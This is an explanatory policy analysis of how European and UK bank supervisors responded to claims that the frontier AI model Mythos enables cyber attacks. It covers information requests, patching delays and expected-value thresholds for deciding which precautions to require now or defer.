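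The Bank is also considering whether to demand stronger recovery plans for the services that matter most to financial stability. Bailey gave the examples of a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank would reconstruct its systems from scratch in an isolated environment, and a "stand-in facility", which would provide a minimum level of service. In October Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said, "It's not enough now to assume that the cyber attackers won't get through" (Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026)).

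The ECB made the most specific demand. On 7 July its supervisory board wrote to the 110 banks it directly supervises, according to *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (Euronews, 2026). The board's chair, Claudia Buch, gave them until 31 October to submit action plans that set out measures, staff and deadlines. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), covers inventories, patching, monitoring, suppliers and recovery. In it, she also tells the banks to fix "without delay" the weaknesses found in earlier inspections and a 2024 stress test.

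The ECB's letter doesn't mention Mythos and describes the change as more than "a risk tied to any single tool", so the ECB won't have to withdraw its instructions if Anthropic's claims turn out to be exaggerated. The ECB also postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September to February so banks could concentrate on the urgent work.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system, published a warning the same day. It had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The warning, *systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), calls for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new models. It says access for only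 some institutions or countries would fragment the EU's financial market.

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has also increased its focus on cybersecurity, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. Buch's letter refers banks to guidance on advanced AI from authorities in Singapore, Canada and Australia, among others.

### Information, access and instructions

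News reports often describe all of this as regulators "responding to Mythos", but the authorities asked for quite different things.

| Authority | Information requested | Model access requested | Instructions or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve, April | None reported | None reported | Take precautions |
| UK authorities, May to July | Evidence of firms' preparedness, through normal supervision | None in the joint statement | Act within existing rules |
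| ECB, July | Action plans by 31 October | None in the letter | Fix known weaknesses without delay |
| ESRB, June warning | None from firms | Access for the EU and its member states | Financial authorities should reflect the risks in their work |
| ESAs, July | Critical IT providers' plans for handling the risks | None in the statement | Examples of measures, with no added requirements |

A request for information takes up some of a firm's staff time and is easy to justify even if the developer's claim is doubtful. The supervisor learns from it how well prepared the firm is, but not how capable the model is. Following an instruction can cost a firm millions, so the supervisor needs better reasons to issue one. A request for access to the model goes to the developer or its government, and even if it succeeds, the supervisor still has to decide what banks should do.

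Bailey accepted that some restriction of access was "an important component of managing the risks", while calling for more international cooperation. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause 'bubble' to burst* reports that in November he asked for "more extensive model testing" before and after release. These views are compatible, because a few competent bodies can test a model without every bank having access to it.

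### How slowly service providers patch

ENISA's November assessment suggests that many organisations would be exposed even to attackers with ordinary tools. According to Help Net Security, 45 per cent of the IT service providers the agency surveyed needed over three months to install critical patches on critical systems, and 43 per cent had gone a full year without a cybersecurity assessment. These companies run systems for other organisations, so one that patches slowly can leave many customers exposed.

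If researchers publish a flaw's details under the 45-day convention, a provider that takes more than three months to install the patch can remain exposed for over six weeks after publication. Attackers sometimes need only hours to build an attack once a flaw is public.

The 45 per cent figure covers only one kind of company and only critical patches on critical systems, so it is not an estimate for all European firms. It comes from a survey of organisations, not from ENISA's index of national cybersecurity, on which the EU averaged 71.53 out of 100. A country can score well for its policies while many of its IT providers patch slowly. Public administrations are slow too, often taking longer than three months to patch, according to it-daily's report on another ENISA study.

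ENISA left its threat rating at "substantial", but the rating did not yet include AI, so it is not evidence that models like Mythos have made little difference.

### When precaution pays

A supervisor can decide whether to require a measure without knowing whether the developer's claim is true. Suppose faster patching would cost a bank 2 million euros and, if the claim is true, would prevent an expected loss of 20 million. That expected loss already accounts for the chance that attackers never obtain such a model or never attack this bank. The expected saving exceeds the cost if the claim has more than a 10 per cent chance of being true, since 10 per cent of 20 million is 2 million.

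Faster patching also stops some ordinary attacks. If that saves the bank 1 million whether or not the claim is true, the claim has to justify only the remaining 1 million of the cost, and the threshold falls to 5 per cent. If it saved 2 million, the measure would pay for itself even if the claim were false.

Rushed patches have the opposite effect. Suppose the bank installs 300 patches a year, and with full testing one of them causes an outage costing 500,000 euros. If hurried testing lets four faulty patches through, outages will cost 2 million instead of 500,000. The extra 1.5 million counts as a cost of the measure. The general formula is

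threshold = (cost + added disruption − benefit even if the claim is false) / loss avoided if the claim is true

| Case, in millions of euros | Cost | Added disruption | Benefit even if false | Loss avoided if true | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching alone | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10% |
| With benefits against known threats | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| With disruption from rushed patches | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 20 | 17.5% |
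| With both | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 20 | 12.5% |

In this example, keeping full testing lowers the threshold from 12.5 to 5 per cent. The ESRB warned that a surge of critical patches might force banks to choose between staying exposed and testing less. A supervisor can make banks less likely to face that choice by requiring them to have enough staff and test systems in advance, although these would add to the cost.

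The bank and its supervisor may also reach different answers. If a successful attack would cost the bank's customers and other banks a further 30 million, the avoided loss is 50 million and the last threshold falls to 5 per cent. A bank that thinks the claim has an 8 per cent chance of being true would lose money on average by acting, while society would gain. This is a good reason for a supervisor to require the measure instead of leaving the decision to the bank.

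All these figures are invented, and a real supervisor would have only rough estimates. A rough estimate is enough, however, if it is clearly above or below the threshold. The supervisor should also judge each measure by the part of the developer's claim that is relevant to it. The case for capacity to sort reports depends mainly on whether the model finds many real flaws, while the case for expensive defences against automated attacks depends on whether it can break into well-defended networks.

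### Does acting reward marketing?

Critics can fairly object that a company shouldn't be able to set the agenda for bank supervision by publishing an alarming claim about its own product. When a finance minister summons bank chiefs on the day of an announcement, the company gets valuable publicity, and other developers may conclude that exaggeration works. The response also takes specialists away from other work. AFME complained that inspections and questionnaires take up the time of the people who have to repair the banks' systems, and asked the ECB to postpone several of these exercises.

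The usual reply is that most of the measures are useful against known threats. Buch wrote that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but make existing ones faster and larger. A bank that repairs a weakness found in an old inspection hasn't wasted its money, even if Mythos proves less capable than claimed.

That is a good argument for inventories and overdue repairs, but it could justify almost any security spending, so the supervisor also has to consider what else the bank would have done with the same staff, and whether there is evidence of harm. Mosk found no measurable rise after the launch in the number of the Glasswing partners' flaws that attackers exploited. This weakens the case for drastic measures, though the study covers only the first months and attackers may obtain better models.

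Supervisors can avoid much of the marketing effect by describing the weakness they want fixed, as the ECB did, and letting the bank choose its tools. The ECB suggests AI tools for finding flaws only "where appropriate" and after a thorough assessment of their benefits and risks. Requiring banks to buy such tools based on the developer's own claims would be much harder to defend.

### Measures that should wait

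A measure should usually wait if it is expensive, hard to reverse and worthwhile only if the claim is true. Suppose replacing a bank's main computer system would cost 30 million, and would avoid 50 million in losses if the claim is true. If the claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true, replacing the system now has an expected gain of 5 million.

If a reliable test will settle the question in three months, the bank could wait and replace the system only if the claim is confirmed. Even if the delay cost it 5 million in expected losses when the claim was true, its expected gain would be 70 per cent of 15 million, or 10.5 million. Waiting is better here, even though the claim is probably true. But if no test is coming, waiting only postpones the decision, so the supervisor should set a date for deciding with whatever evidence is available by then.

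On this reasoning, supervisors should wait for better evidence before they require banks to replace a working system solely because of Mythos, build a costly stand-in facility or buy a particular AI product. But known threats may already justify replacing a system that its maker no longer supports. Supervisors also shouldn't let banks install patches automatically on payment systems until they have shown that they can test and reverse those patches.

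Lawmakers should also wait before weakening disclosure rules. AFME wants them to remove duties to notify customers about exploited flaws, because frequent notices could damage confidence in the financial system. Removing these duties might be reasonable if the notices helped attackers more than customers, but it would also hide evidence supervisors need to judge whether attacks are increasing.
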